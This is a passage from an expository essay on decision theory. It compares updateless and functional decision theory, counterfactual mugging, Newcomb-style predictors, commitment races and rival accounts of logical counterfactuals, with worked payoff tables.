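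*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, sets the two versions beside evidential decision theory. With U for the payoff, o for the observation and E for an expected value, we can write the three rules as follows:

```
Evidential:  choose the action a with the highest   E[U | o, A(o) = a]
UDT 1.0:     choose the action a with the highest   E[U | A(o) = a]
UDT 1.1:     choose the policy π with the highest   E[U | A = π],
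             then take the action π(o)
```

Under the second rule the agent no longer takes its observation as given, and under the third it also chooses a policy instead of an action. Counterfactual mugging needs only the first change, because the agent makes a single decision, A(tails), and just has to judge it as it would have before the coin landed. In the two-label problem the first change makes no difference, because the prize is the same whichever label the agent has, so the agent learns nothing useful about the prize from its label.

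Some readers disputed that Dai's problem calls for a new rule. One pointed out that an agent can choose each output separately and still win if it starts with suitable expectations. If it expects to press right after label 2 whatever it does after label 1, it will press left after label 1. If it also expects to press left after label 1 whatever it does after label 2, it will press right after label 2. Another reader called this cheating, because the designer has picked the winning strategy in advance and presented it as the agent's intuition. The old rule does allow success, but it also allows an agent to expect, correctly, that it will toss a coin after either label, and such an agent has no reason to change.

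An agent can fail to coordinate its choices even when one policy is best, so it needs more than the tie-breaking rule that the two-label problem may suggest. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. We toss a coin, show the result to an agent, and let it ask for $10 or $20. We also simulate what it would have asked for after the other result, and we pay nothing if the two requests differ. The best policy is to ask for $20 in both cases. But suppose the agent believes that it would ask for $20 after the other result with probability r, whatever it does now. Asking for $20 then brings 20r on average and asking for $10 brings 10(1 − r), so it asks for $20 only if r is above one third. An agent that expects to ask for $10 in the other case will therefore ask for $10 in this one, and its expectation will be correct. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing "$20 in both cases" directly with "$10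 in both cases".

### How functional decision theory treats observations

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a closely related theory. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best results. Changing that output in imagination also changes an accurate prediction, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Their formula adapts Pearl's interventions:

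FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for its observations, and V for the value of the outcome. G is a graph of how changing one fact, including a mathematical one, would change others. In causal decision theory, an agent revises its beliefs after an observation and then intervenes on its action. In the formula above, the observation only determines which output the agent intervenes on. For example, an agent with label 1 intervenes on its output for label 1.

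The formula therefore selects one action at a time, like UDT 1.0. Its recommendation in the two-label problem depends on what G implies about A(2) when A(1) changes, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph in general. In a footnote, they said they preferred a version in which the agent compares policies, but left it out for simplicity because they thought it made a difference only in certain multi-agent problems.

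A contributor to *Let’s Discuss Functional Decision Theory* answered with a problem for one agent. The agent will learn whether a mathematical quantity is 0 or 1, and then take action 0 or action 1. A predictor that doesn't know the quantity estimates p₀, the probability that the agent takes action 1 on learning "0", and p₁, the probability that it takes action 1 on learning "1". The payoff depends only on these estimates:

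p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)².

| On learning "0", the agent takes | On learning "1", the agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | Action 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | Action 0 | −99 |
| Action 0 | Action 1 | −100 |
| Action 1 | Action 1 | 1 |

An agent that would take action 0 in both cases does far worse if it changes only one of them, and slightly better if it changes both. If it can randomise, it can improve in small steps, which an agent restricted to definite actions can't do. Raising p₀ half a percentage point above p₁ increases the payoff a little, and then raising p₁ to match increases it a little more. The agent could reach the best policy in two hundred such rounds.

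A reply accepted that the footnote was wrong but defended a weaker claim, that choosing policies matters only in problems we can recast as having several agents who must coordinate before making their observations. This is probably true, but it excludes very little. We can always treat the agent with label 1 and the agent with label 2 as separate players, and they need to coordinate whenever the best action for one depends on what the other does. More usefully, Soares said in the same discussion that he used to attribute to policy selection many results that come from not updating on observations. For example, an agent following his theory refuses to pay a blackmailer because of how refusing affects the situation in which nobody blackmails it. The agent needs to choose only a single output, as in counterfactual mugging.

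### The number of policies

Comparing whole policies takes a lot of computation. With k possible actions and n possible observations, there are kⁿ policies, because the agent can combine any action for one observation with any action for each of the others. Two actions and ten observations give 1,024 policies, whereas choosing an action separately for each observation would take only 20 evaluations. With two actions and thirty observations, there are more than a billion policies.

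The number of policies grows even faster when the agent describes its situation by listing facts. Ten yes-or-no facts distinguish 1,024 situations, so an agent with two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a 309-digit number.

The agent can often avoid most of the work of comparing every combination of outputs. In the version of the mugging where Omega asks for $100 after either coin result, the agent's two outputs contribute separately to its total, so it can find the best policy by choosing each output on its own. This works whenever the expected payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one output. If an event links only two of ten situations, the agent can compare the four combinations for that pair and choose the other eight outputs one by one. It must search every combination only when the payoff has no structure of this kind, but it needs to know which situations are linked before it can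 choose any outputs separately.

The size of the search matters less to someone who only wants to define a good decision. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the "best available policy" for any environment and any set of preferences, to establish what a practical method should approximate.

One difficulty with the definition is that someone has to list the situations. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all of them. Alice could plan for both cards in the hidden-card game because she knew what the cards were. Someone who has never imagined Omega has no policy specifically for a request from Omega, although they might have a general rule that covers it.

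### What an agent gains and loses by learning

Foreseeing situations is part of a wider trade-off that Soto describes. An agent that learns a fact can use it, but if its later actions depend on that fact, it may stop cooperating with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. If it keeps its actions independent of the fact, it preserves the cooperation but has to act on what it believed beforehand.

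In his example, Omega offers an agent a deal that depends on the trillionth digit of pi, without revealing the digit. If the digit is odd, the agent pays $100. If it is even, Omega pays $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have accepted the deal even after learning that the digit was odd. An agent whose answer never depends on the digit accepts, and expects ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. An agent that works out the digit and acts on it would refuse if the digit were odd, so the agent gets nothing in either case.

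Soto also imagines a television host who asks whether the same digit is odd or even. If a correct answer is worth $2,000, the agent's prospects before anyone has worked out the digit are as follows:

| What the agent does with the digit | Average from Omega | Average from the quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never works it out | $450 | $1,000 | $1,450 |
| Works it out and always acts on it | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
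| Works it out and uses it only in the quiz | $450 | $2,000 | $2,450 |

The last policy seems to remove the trade-off. Yudkowsky made this objection to Soto, arguing that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares had already made the same claim for functional decision theory, in contrast to evidential decision theory. In Transparent Newcomb, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold because it knows that it would take both boxes if it saw a full one, and that the predictor would therefore leave the box empty. An agent that acts as it would have committed to act doesn't need the blindfold.

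Soto agreed that an agent can learn a fact without acting on it. His trade-off concerns which facts the agent's later actions should depend on, and the agent has to decide this before it learns them. The decision is easy in the table because we know the agent will face one deal and one quiz. An agent that didn't foresee the deal would have no reason to make an exception for it, and one that didn't foresee the quiz might not bother to work out the digit. The agent also can't wait to see which facts are safe to use, because if its rule for sorting facts depends on what they are, its actions already depend on them, and if the rule doesn't, the agent is still relying on its original beliefs.

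The danger of relying on early beliefs is clearest in the game of chicken. Suppose a driver gains 10 by going straight if the other swerves, loses 100 in a crash, and gets 0 by swerving. If the other driver swerves with probability y, going straight is worth 10y − 100(1 − y), which is positive when y is above about 91%. A driver who initially thinks the other is 95% likely to swerve might commit to going straight at once. If she thought for longer, she might learn that he had already committed, and then she would have to swerve, so she has a reason not to think about it. But if he starts with the same belief, he will commit too, and each loses 100. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. A driver who watches and responds never crashes into a committed opponent, but anyone who knows how she decides can make her swerve by committing first.

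Soto doubted that greater intelligence would solve this. Improving makes some tasks easier, such as beating a human at Go, but it doesn't help you beat a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. Better reasoners may find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of one another, and Soto saw no general reason to expect cooperation to prevail.

### Partial updatelessness

An agent that may learn three facts, p, q and r, can commit itself to disregarding any combination of them, from none to all three, which gives eight possible commitments. Disregarding p and q is more updateless than disregarding p alone. But disregarding p alone is neither more nor less updateless than disregarding q alone, so the commitments can't all be ranked on a single scale.

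A commenter added that a commitment can also involve chance or conditions. An agent might disregard a fact with some fixed probability, or use five facts only if at least three of them are true. In practice no agent has a full list of what it might learn, so Soto describes commitments as programs that accept some pieces of information and reject others. The agent can adopt such a program without knowing everything it will reject. Working out the program's behavior in more detail might reveal the information the agent hoped to keep out of its decisions.

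One proposal is to act on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it pays in a mugging that uses an ordinary coin. It refuses in a mugging that uses a digit of pi, which the commenter who suggested this was willing to accept because such situations seem rare. Soto raised two objections:

1. There may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, a point he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine.
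2. Other agents may not agree to act on all their calculations. They could commit themselves early and take advantage of those who keep thinking.

The commenter answered the first objection by saying that a program has a definite input channel, so we can count what arrives through it as observation and what the program works out internally as calculation. This is a good answer for a program in isolation, although a pocket calculator's display would then count as an observation even when it shows the result of a sum. The second objection is harder to dismiss because it depends on what other agents do.

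We could also draw the line at a stage of thinking. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a briefly run inductor chooses how to use the results of a longer run. *CDT=EDT=UDT* explains why choosing the stage is awkward. Updateless decision theory needs fixed starting beliefs, but a logical inductor revises its beliefs as it calculates, so no stage is clearly the right place to stop. *CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests instead asking how an agent could learn updateless behaviour, though its author no longer endorses the particular direction it proposed.

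Under *open-minded updatelessness*, an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered revises its starting beliefs to include it, then reconsiders its policy. Suppose an agent had decided to pay Omega without ever considering No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse. If the agent now realises that it should have given No-mega a probability of 40% from the start, it switches to refusing, because paying is better only when that probability is below about 33%. An agent that kept its original beliefs would go on paying. The open-minded agent still doesn't count the coin landing tails as a reason to refuse, because it had always known that this could happen.

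Soto thinks this approach helps identify which partial commitments are likely to do more good than harm, though it doesn't remove the trade-off. A defender replied that if the agent knows of a specific way reconsidering could hurt it, such as another agent that would punish it, the open-minded approach can itself lead the agent to stop reconsidering. If the agent knows of no such danger, the defender argued, it has no particular reason to expect one. This seems reasonable as advice to a single agent, but it doesn't prevent a commitment race, in which an agent may settle on a policy before it has thought of the danger.

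### Adjudicators and contracts

Agents that know different things can still choose a policy together if they share some of their reasoning. Nesov calls the shared part an *adjudicator*, a computation built from what the agents know in common about each other. Each agent lets the adjudicator influence what it does, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the others' thinking.

This gives a practical answer to how much knowledge an agent should set aside. The adjudicator should know little enough that all the agents can share it, but enough to reach a decision with the time and memory available. The right amount varies from group to group, so an agent might take part in several adjudicators with different amounts of knowledge. Agent U, who doesn't know the digit of pi, plays a similar role for O and E.

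A very simple adjudicator for the two-label problem could choose "left after 1, right after 2" before either label is known, and the agent would consult it in both situations.

```
                  +--> A(1) --+
adjudicator ------+           +--> $10 prize
                  +--> A(2) --+
```

The adjudicator is in the common logical past of the two outputs, and the agent can use it to match them. The prize is in their common logical future because the predictor reads both outputs, so the agent has a reason to match them. If each button paid a fixed amount, the agent could still use the adjudicator but would gain nothing by coordinating. If the predictor offered the prize but the agent had no shared procedure, it would have a reason to coordinate but might do no better than by tossing coins.

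Dai's copies share a procedure because they run the same program, and the predictor's two queries also go to one program. Different programs may not agree on how to break a tie. One participant in the discussion of Dai's problem asked what would happen if Omega labelled two such agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Another suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs first, but others found that people also commonly list spades first. An adjudicator can solve this by fixing an order, provided that both agents know about it and follow it.

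Contracts can create this kind of coordination where it doesn't yet exist. A contract here is also a computation, and those who sign it agree to let it influence their decisions. They choose it for the values it serves, since they usually can't know exactly what it will require of them until everyone has signed. The contract can then select one policy for all the signatories based on who they are, so each potential signatory has some influence over what the others will do. Signing may be an ordinary decision that an agent makes after learning about the others, but the contract selects its policy without updating on any one signatory's situation.

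An agent can also leave a coalition of this kind by no longer listening to it, which Nesov suggests is a natural way to limit how updateless the agent is. But a predictor may take this into account. If an agent would leave as soon as the coin landed tails, Omega has no reason to expect it to pay.

### Who gets the gains

None of this specifies how to share the benefits when the parties want different things. Dai's revised theory works for agents with the same program and preferences. He suspected there might be no general way to derive a good and fair outcome from each agent's own reasoning about logical connections. After all, such reasoning had failed to coordinate even two copies of one agent. He suggested that we might need to specify a fair way to combine preferences and, at the same time, work out how to get agents to join in.

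Suppose that a contract can carry out one of three policies for two agents who will find themselves in different situations:

| Policy | First agent's gain | Second agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the first agent | 100 | 0 |
| Favour the second agent | 0 | 90 |
| Compromise | 45 | 45 |

A rule that maximises the total selects the first policy, while one that maximises the smaller gain selects the compromise. If the agents could pay each other, they could choose the first policy and split the proceeds, 50 each. For cases without such payments, one participant in the discussion reported that the bargaining literature contains many solutions, none of them clearly the best. Payments are especially difficult between counterfactual branches because nobody can carry money from heads to tails. Omega's game allows a kind of exchange between the branches, but only under rules that Omega sets.

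A single agent with settled preferences seems to avoid the problem, since it can weight each branch by its probability, but one argument questions this. A common defence of maximising expected value is that people who don't will make choices that conflict with one another. An updateless agent chooses a policy only once, so it has no other choice for this one to conflict with. The defence still partly applies, because the agent's preferences among the policies it might have chosen can be consistent or inconsistent, but we can't tell which from its behaviour. For example, an agent that gave tails 99.5% of the weight, although the coin was fair, would value paying Omega at 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50. It would refuse, and none of its other actions would contradict that choice.

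## Can the same facts be explained without logical counterfactuals?

In Omega's game, an agent has a reason to pay only if the prize after heads depends on A(tails). So far we have described this dependence by asking what would follow if a computation had a different output, even though logic already settles its output. Anyone who wants to avoid such suppositions can try to explain the same cases by ordinary causes, by evidence, or by the agent's uncertainty about who it is.

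### The program as a common cause

The simplest alternative explanation is that the agent's program causes both the prediction and the action. In the two-label problem, suppose the predictor copies the program on Monday, runs the copy on "label 1" and then on "label 2", and puts $10 in an envelope if the outputs differ. On Friday the agent receives one label and presses a button.

```
                      +--> test run, label 1 --+
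program on Monday ----+                        +--> $10 in envelope
                      +--> test run, label 2 --+
                      |
                      +--> agent presses a button on Friday
```

Both test runs really happened, on the same computer, so the $10 has two ordinary causes. An engineer can find out why the envelope is empty by reading the log of the two runs, without considering any situation that didn't occur. We can also keep the event tree, because its branches are the labels the agent might receive on Friday, and both runs came before the split.

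A defender of logical counterfactuals can accept all of this. The predictor can learn about the agent from the test runs because the copy and the agent compute the same function, and they do so because one was copied from the other. The two sides still disagree about how much the agent should regard as up to it on Friday.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, drew diagrams that locate the dispute. They include the agent's decision, D, and the rule that produces it, which we can call R. In Newcomb's problem, R influences the decision and also, through the predictor's method, the prediction. With U for the payoff, three decision theories tell the agent to maximise different quantities:

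```
Causal:      E[U | do(D = d), observations]
Evidential:  E[U | D = d, observations]
Functional:  E[U | do(R = r)]
```

Setting D cuts it off from R and leaves the prediction as it was, whereas setting R changes both.

Setting R can be an ordinary event. If an agent can install a rule before the predictor examines it, installing "take one box" will cause the predictor to fill the box, so a causal decision theorist has good reason to install it. The same is true of a rule of paying Omega. The common-cause and logical accounts therefore have the same implications for commitments made beforehand.

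### Choices made after the observation

An agent that made no commitment has to choose after seeing the full box in Transparent Newcomb, or after hearing that the coin landed tails. A causal agent that sees the full box takes both boxes, and so does an evidential agent, because its action gives it no further evidence about a prediction it has already seen. A functional agent takes only the full box.

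MacDermott and colleagues attribute this difference to the third formula leaving out the observations, rather than to logical causation. A causal theory that intervened on the rule and left out the observations would also take one box, because the physical and logical diagrams of this problem are identical.

We can check the same point on counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor. The table shows how much better paying looks than refusing:

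| | Agent takes "tails" into account | Agent sets "tails" aside |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | −$100 | −$50 |
| Intervene on the rule | −$100 | $4,950 |

Paying looks worthwhile only if the agent both intervenes on its rule and sets the observation aside. Neither step requires logical causation if the predictor examined the rule itself, so the common-cause account can explain why paying looks worthwhile. But like the logical account, it still has to explain why an agent should set aside something it knows.

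The two accounts give different diagrams when nobody examines the agent's rule. MacDermott and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which you and your twin run identical source code, which compiles into the same policy for each of you. If an intervention on your policy changes only what your own copy of the code compiled into, your twin's policy doesn't change, and you should defect. If it changes how the code compiles everywhere, your twin's policy changes too, and you should cooperate. Pearl's notion of causation is physical, so the common-cause account uses the first kind of intervention and you defect, even though your twin is certain to do whatever you do.

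A causal theorist can reply that the shared code is already fixed and that defecting gains you something either way. Yudkowsky and Soares answered this kind of argument by having the agent reason about the function it is computing, instead of a "predisposition" that caused both its act and the prediction. The agent thinks it foolish to imagine its action changing while the function's output stays the same, though it doesn't believe that its action sends any signal to the predictor.

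Their answer also exposes a weakness in treating R as a single variable. The predictor copied the agent's rule on Monday. If the agent is still deciding on Friday, changing its rule then can't physically affect the copy. The common-cause account can keep the prediction and the action together only if we suppose that the rule had been different since Monday. That supposition is consistent, but it no longer describes anything the agent can cause when it chooses.

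### An agent that might be the simulation

Causal decision theory can recommend paying after tails if the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or a copy. Suppose that after heads, and only then, Omega simulates the agent hearing that the coin landed tails. The simulation and the real agent hear the same request. Let s be the probability an agent gives to being the simulation, and suppose it cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to award $10,000. If it is real, paying costs $100. Paying is worthwhile when

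10,000s − 100(1 − s) > 0,

which holds whenever s is above about 1%. If s is ½, the expected gain is $4,950, exactly the value of paying as judged before the toss.

This result is elegant because the agent doesn't have to set aside anything it knows. It has heard that the coin landed tails, but the simulation hears the same thing when the coin lands heads, so the agent hasn't learned how the coin landed.

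But this explanation depends on what the simulation cares about. If Omega switches the simulation off as soon as it answers, it will never spend the $10,000. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself gains nothing by paying if it is the simulation and loses $100 if it is real, so it should refuse. Requiring it to care about the real agent would change its preferences, which a decision theory normally takes as given.

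The explanation also doesn't help when the agent knows who it is. If one twin in the prisoner's dilemma wears a red hat and the other a blue one, each knows which twin it is. Their choices still match, provided the colour doesn't affect how they decide.

A predictor that uses proofs is a more direct test. Suppose Omega proves from the agent's code that A(tails) is "pay", without ever running the program. The agent can't be a simulation, so s is 0 and paying just costs $100. The stakes, Omega's accuracy and the prize's dependence on A(tails) are all unchanged, so the advice has changed only because Omega used a different method.

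One might answer that a proof which traces every step of the agent's reasoning is a simulation in another notation. That is plausible for such a proof, but in Agent Simulates Predictor a short general argument was enough. A better defence is that the agent seldom knows how Omega works. If there is a probability m that Omega simulates, and otherwise it uses proofs, the expected gain from paying is

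½ × 10,000m − ½ × 100,

which is positive when m is above 1%. Uncertainty about being a simulation may therefore give an agent good reason to pay in many cases. It doesn't explain the dependence in general, because the dependence remains when the agent is certain that nobody has simulated it.

### The action as evidence

Evidential decision theory does not need to distinguish simulation from proof. An agent's action in one situation is evidence of what it would do in a similar one, and therefore of anything a predictor did based on what it would do there. This is why an evidential agent cooperates with its twin, even if their hats are different colours.

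But evidence about another situation is useful only if the agent doesn't already know how that situation affects its own. When the coin lands tails, an evidential agent that pays learns that Omega would have given it the prize after heads. It also knows that the coin didn't land heads, so paying still looks $100 worse than refusing.

A decision can also be evidence about a cause it doesn't affect. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also kills them, while smoking itself is harmless. If nearly all smokers have the lesion, deciding to smoke seems to be bad news, but refraining wouldn't remove the lesion. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the agent can notice its own desire to smoke. Once it knows about the desire, its decision provides no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. This is a good reply when the agent can see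 everything that influences its choice, but an agent that doesn't fully know its own preferences may still choose wrongly.

In the two-label problem, evidential theory has the same difficulty as the original version of updateless decision theory. It accounts for a connection between the two outputs, but it doesn't give the agent a way to make them differ.

### Demski's argument for matching expectations

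Demski argued, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that the counterfactual and evidential approaches should give each action the same value. What an agent thinks would happen if it took an action should match what it would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Otherwise someone can sell the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a net loss.

He has used a small version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in a transparent box and either $10 or nothing in an opaque box. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or both. If the agent treats the contents as independent of its action, it values taking only the opaque box at $5. If it learned that it had taken only that box, it would expect $10. A bookmaker can exploit this gap with a contract that is void if the agent takes both boxes. If the agent takes one box, the contract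 pays the contents of the opaque box minus $5, so the agent receives $5 if the box is full and owes $5 if it is empty.

1. Before choosing, the agent sees a 50% chance that it will take one box, in which case it expects to receive $5. It values the contract at $2.50 and buys it for $2.
2. While choosing, it treats the box as equally likely to be full or empty whatever it does. If it takes one box, the contract is as likely to cost $5 as to pay $5, and if it takes both, the contract is void. Either way the contract seems worthless, so the agent sells it back for $1.
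3. The agent has lost $1 on the bets, whichever action it takes.

If the agent thinks it will take one box with probability P, and the bookmaker subtracts the causal value 10P instead of $5, the agent would pay at most 10P(1 − P) dollars for such a contract. At P = 1%, that is about ten cents. As *Dutch-Booking CDT* notes, the loss shrinks with the probability of the action, so a gap between the two expectations is easier to defend for actions the agent is very unlikely to take.

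The obvious objection is that a causal agent should know it will take both boxes, so it wouldn't buy the contract. Demski accepted that the argument covers only actions with a positive probability just before the choice, but replied that an agent can follow a fixed procedure without yet knowing what it will recommend. This seems right for an agent that is still thinking, but a critic can still object to the assumption that buying the contract doesn't influence the later choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also supports the general charge. It presents a single choice in which causal decision theory leads an agent to accept an expected loss, then extends it to a Dutch book spread over time.

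Demski didn't conclude that agents should simply use evidential theory, because it fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it only because its reasoning is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. The trouble has the same source as the spurious counterfactual about the $10 note:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.
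2. It will then stay put, unless its reasoning is inconsistent.
3. If it crosses anyway, its reasoning must be inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. Crossing therefore leads to −10 if the agent can prove that it does. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, and it never crosses.

Demski proposes letting counterfactual expectations match conditional ones in real situations without calculating them from the conditional ones. Suppose the agent counterfactually expects 10 from crossing. This expectation can stay at 10 even in the imagined case where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, so the agent may still cross for a good reason. Step 2 then fails, and there is no proof that crossing is bad. The conditional expectation can therefore also be 10, which leaves no gap for the bookmaker to exploit.

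He had not worked out what would keep the two expectations from diverging, and he described the proposal as a rough account of unfinished work. He also said that it doesn't deal with counterfactual mugging, which needs a separate theory of how to set knowledge aside. Even if the argument succeeds, it constrains how an agent values its actions after an observation but doesn't replace the comparison of policies across observations.

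### Doing without counterfactual outputs

Jessica Taylor tried to avoid logical counterfactuals. She imagined a robot that reads its own source code and then goes left. Later it runs the code and finds that it outputs "left" given what the robot observed. If the robot wonders what would have happened had it gone right, it seems to be imagining that the same code gives a different output on the same observations, which is a contradiction.

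In one of her alternatives, there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can look for statements of the form "if I go right, I get at least $10" and choose the action with the best guarantee. Afterwards it knows that it went left, so every statement beginning "if I went right" is trivially true and no longer useful.

This keeps nearly everything a deliberating agent needs, but it makes others' choices hard to judge. Someone who already knows that the robot will go left can't use the robot's statements to decide whether going right would have been better. The approach also inherits the problem of spurious counterfactuals, and Taylor came to prefer a different approach.

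On her other proposal, the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had read its code and then gone right, its code would have been different, and so it would have read something different. This imagined world contains no contradiction, but it violates the usual assumption that what an agent has seen by a certain time can depend only on what it did earlier, because the code the robot reads depends on what it does afterward.

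Demski doubted that these consistent worlds would be good guides to action. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. The people who would write such a program might live in a very different world, perhaps one where going right pays $100. The agent might then go right because of rewards that don't exist in its own world. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a program which always picks the best option would pick the worse one.

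A commenter suggested imagining a program like the original except for its output in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to carry out her idea. This approach keeps the imagined world close to ours, and it works particularly well for predictors. To find out whether the prize depends on A(tails), we can give Omega a program that differs from A only in refusing after tails, so we don't have to suppose that any computation gives an output that logic rules out.

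Neither of Taylor's alternatives removes the fact that one program has outputs for several observations. She and Demski disagreed about how much this fact already assumes. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and consider three ways of writing down what the agent does after tails:

| Statement | Its status once we know the coin landed heads |
|---|---|
| "If the coin landed tails, the agent pays" | True of every agent, because the coin didn't land tails |
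| The probability that the agent pays, given tails | Undefined, because tails now has probability zero |
| A(tails) = pay | True of some agents and false of others |

Demski argued that only the last of these treats the unrealised situation as having a definite answer, so anyone who describes an agent as a function has already accepted a kind of counterfactual.

Taylor replied that when the observation is a sensory input, A(tails) = pay is a logical fact, which we can establish without supposing that logic is different. Her reply is convincing about the output, but Demski is right that the function contains information about situations that never occur.

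### Which facts to hold fixed

Even when an alternative is consistent, we have to decide what stays the same in it. Suppose you guess heads and a fair coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, you would presumably have been right, because the coin would still have landed tails. But we could also describe the situation by your guess and whether it matches the coin. If we change your guess and keep the mismatch fixed, the coin would have landed heads and you would have been wrong again.

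| Guess | Coin | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No | ¼ |
| Heads | Tails | Yes | ¼ |
| Tails | Heads | Yes | ¼ |
| Tails | Tails | No | ¼ |

The probabilities don't determine which description to use, because your guess carries no information about the coin or about whether the two differ. Holding fixed whatever is simplest doesn't help either. If we take "they differ" as a basic fact, the coin becomes the exclusive-or of that fact and your guess. With a real coin, we can settle this because we know that guesses don't influence tosses. But a logical inductor has only probabilities for mathematical statements, and there is no agreed theory of what causes what among those statements.

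This puzzle affects joint dependence. In the two-label problem, changing A(1) changes the prize if we hold A(2) fixed. If we instead hold fixed whether the two outputs differ, A(2) also changes and the prize stays the same. So the prize depends on both situations only if the two outputs are the right things to vary.

We have good reason to vary the outputs when the predictor runs the agent. Its program makes two calls and compares the results, so an engineer can change one result, leave the other alone and see what the program does next. The program never calculates A(2) from A(1) and the comparison. The same argument applies to a predictor that proves what each output is and then compares them. It is weaker for someone who has only observed that certain signs go with certain behaviour, and who can't tell from those observations which facts determine the others.

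What we hold fixed can also depend on what we know. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Player 2 hears either that Player 1 will choose A or that both players will make the same choice. Player 2 chooses A in both cases, and the physical situation is the same apart from the message. But when we imagine Player 2 choosing B, we hold Player 1's choice fixed after the first message and change it to B after the second.

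The example shows that two people can reasonably use different counterfactuals for the same events. It is also meant to show that logical counterfactuals reflect a state of knowledge rather than the physical world. But a reliable promise that the players will match can justify inferring one choice from the other without making either choice depend on the other. If Player 1 would choose A whatever Player 2's program was like, we could replace Player 2's program with one that chooses B, and Player 1 would still choose A. The promise would then be false.

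### Beliefs that nobody tests

Soto argued that beliefs about such connections may remain a matter of opinion even among very capable agents. Two reasoners can settle a disagreement about a digit of pi by calculating it, but there may be nothing to calculate when they disagree about what would have followed from a choice that nobody made.

In his example, Alice and Bob know each other's source code, but neither has time to work out everything the other will do. Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation. She expects Bob to react badly, based on patterns she has seen in other programs, so she doesn't make it. Bob has learned different patterns and expects he would have cooperated in response. They miss a chance to cooperate, and because Alice never makes the commitment, neither gets evidence of having been wrong.

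Talking may not help. If Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", Bob learns for certain that her program produces this announcement. He still has to judge what her program would do if he said it, and his methods may give a different answer from hers. The agents could test some of these beliefs by occasionally trying actions they don't expect to be best, but such experiments can lead to bad outcomes and might disrupt existing cooperation.

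Repeated experience can fail for a similar reason. Suppose an agent in the earlier Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10 takes one box and finds $10. It concludes that taking both would have yielded $11 if it thinks the contents were independent of its action, or $1 if it thinks they depended on its decision. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes how a logical inductor might keep believing the $11 figure indefinitely, because both views agree about what happened. Demski hoped to avoid this with bets that are refunded when their condition turns out false. Traders who wrongly predict $11 from taking both boxes would then lose money whenever the agent takes both, and traders who predict correctly would no longer lose money when it doesn't.

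Soto thought permanent disagreement was possible but unlikely to be decisive. The most efficient methods for predicting mathematics might also lead capable agents to similar views about alternatives that never happened. But the number of possible interactions may grow much faster than the number anyone observes. He put the chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming that coordination was their only aim.

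His argument does not affect the agent's own outputs. Two people who disagree about A(tails) can settle it by running the program, even if the coin landed heads, as long as the program finishes and they agree on the exact input.

"If A(tails) = refuse, then Bob defects" is different when A in fact pays. If Bob's program reads the agent's code, we can give it an altered version that refuses after tails. But many programs refuse after tails. One might be A with a single exception added, while another might refuse because it is generally untrustworthy, and Bob might cooperate with only one of them. If Bob's program resembles A but never reads it, there is no input to alter, and Soto's worry applies here in full.

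A predictor with a definite rule falls between these cases. If Omega's program takes two answers and pays when they differ, we can feed it any pair of answers and see whether it pays. We then know how the prize depends on the answers without settling what else would have been different about an agent that gave them.

### Three predictors compared

The table applies each account to a predictor that awards $10 if A(1) and A(2) differ. The predictor may run the program on both labels, prove what the program outputs, or read signs that correlate with certain outputs, as the driver in the desert read a face. Each entry shows whether the account implies that the prize depends on what the agent would do in both situations.

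| Account | Simulation | Proof | Reading signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactuals | Yes | Yes | Only if the signs reflect how the agent decides |
| Common cause | Yes, because both test runs are ordinary causes of the prize | Only through the code, since neither output has to occur as an event | No, if the signs and the outputs merely share earlier causes |
| Uncertainty about being a simulation | Yes, through runs that the agent might itself be | No, because there is no simulated agent | No, for the same reason |
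| Evidential conditionals | No, but each output can be evidence about the prize | No, but each output can be evidence about the prize | No, but the outputs are evidence as far as the signs correlate with them |
| No facts about what would have happened | No, although the prize follows from two facts about the program | No, although the prize follows from two facts about the program | No |
| Source code that depends on policy | Yes, because a program with either output changed can bring a different prize | Yes, for the same reason | Only if a program with different outputs would have shown different signs |
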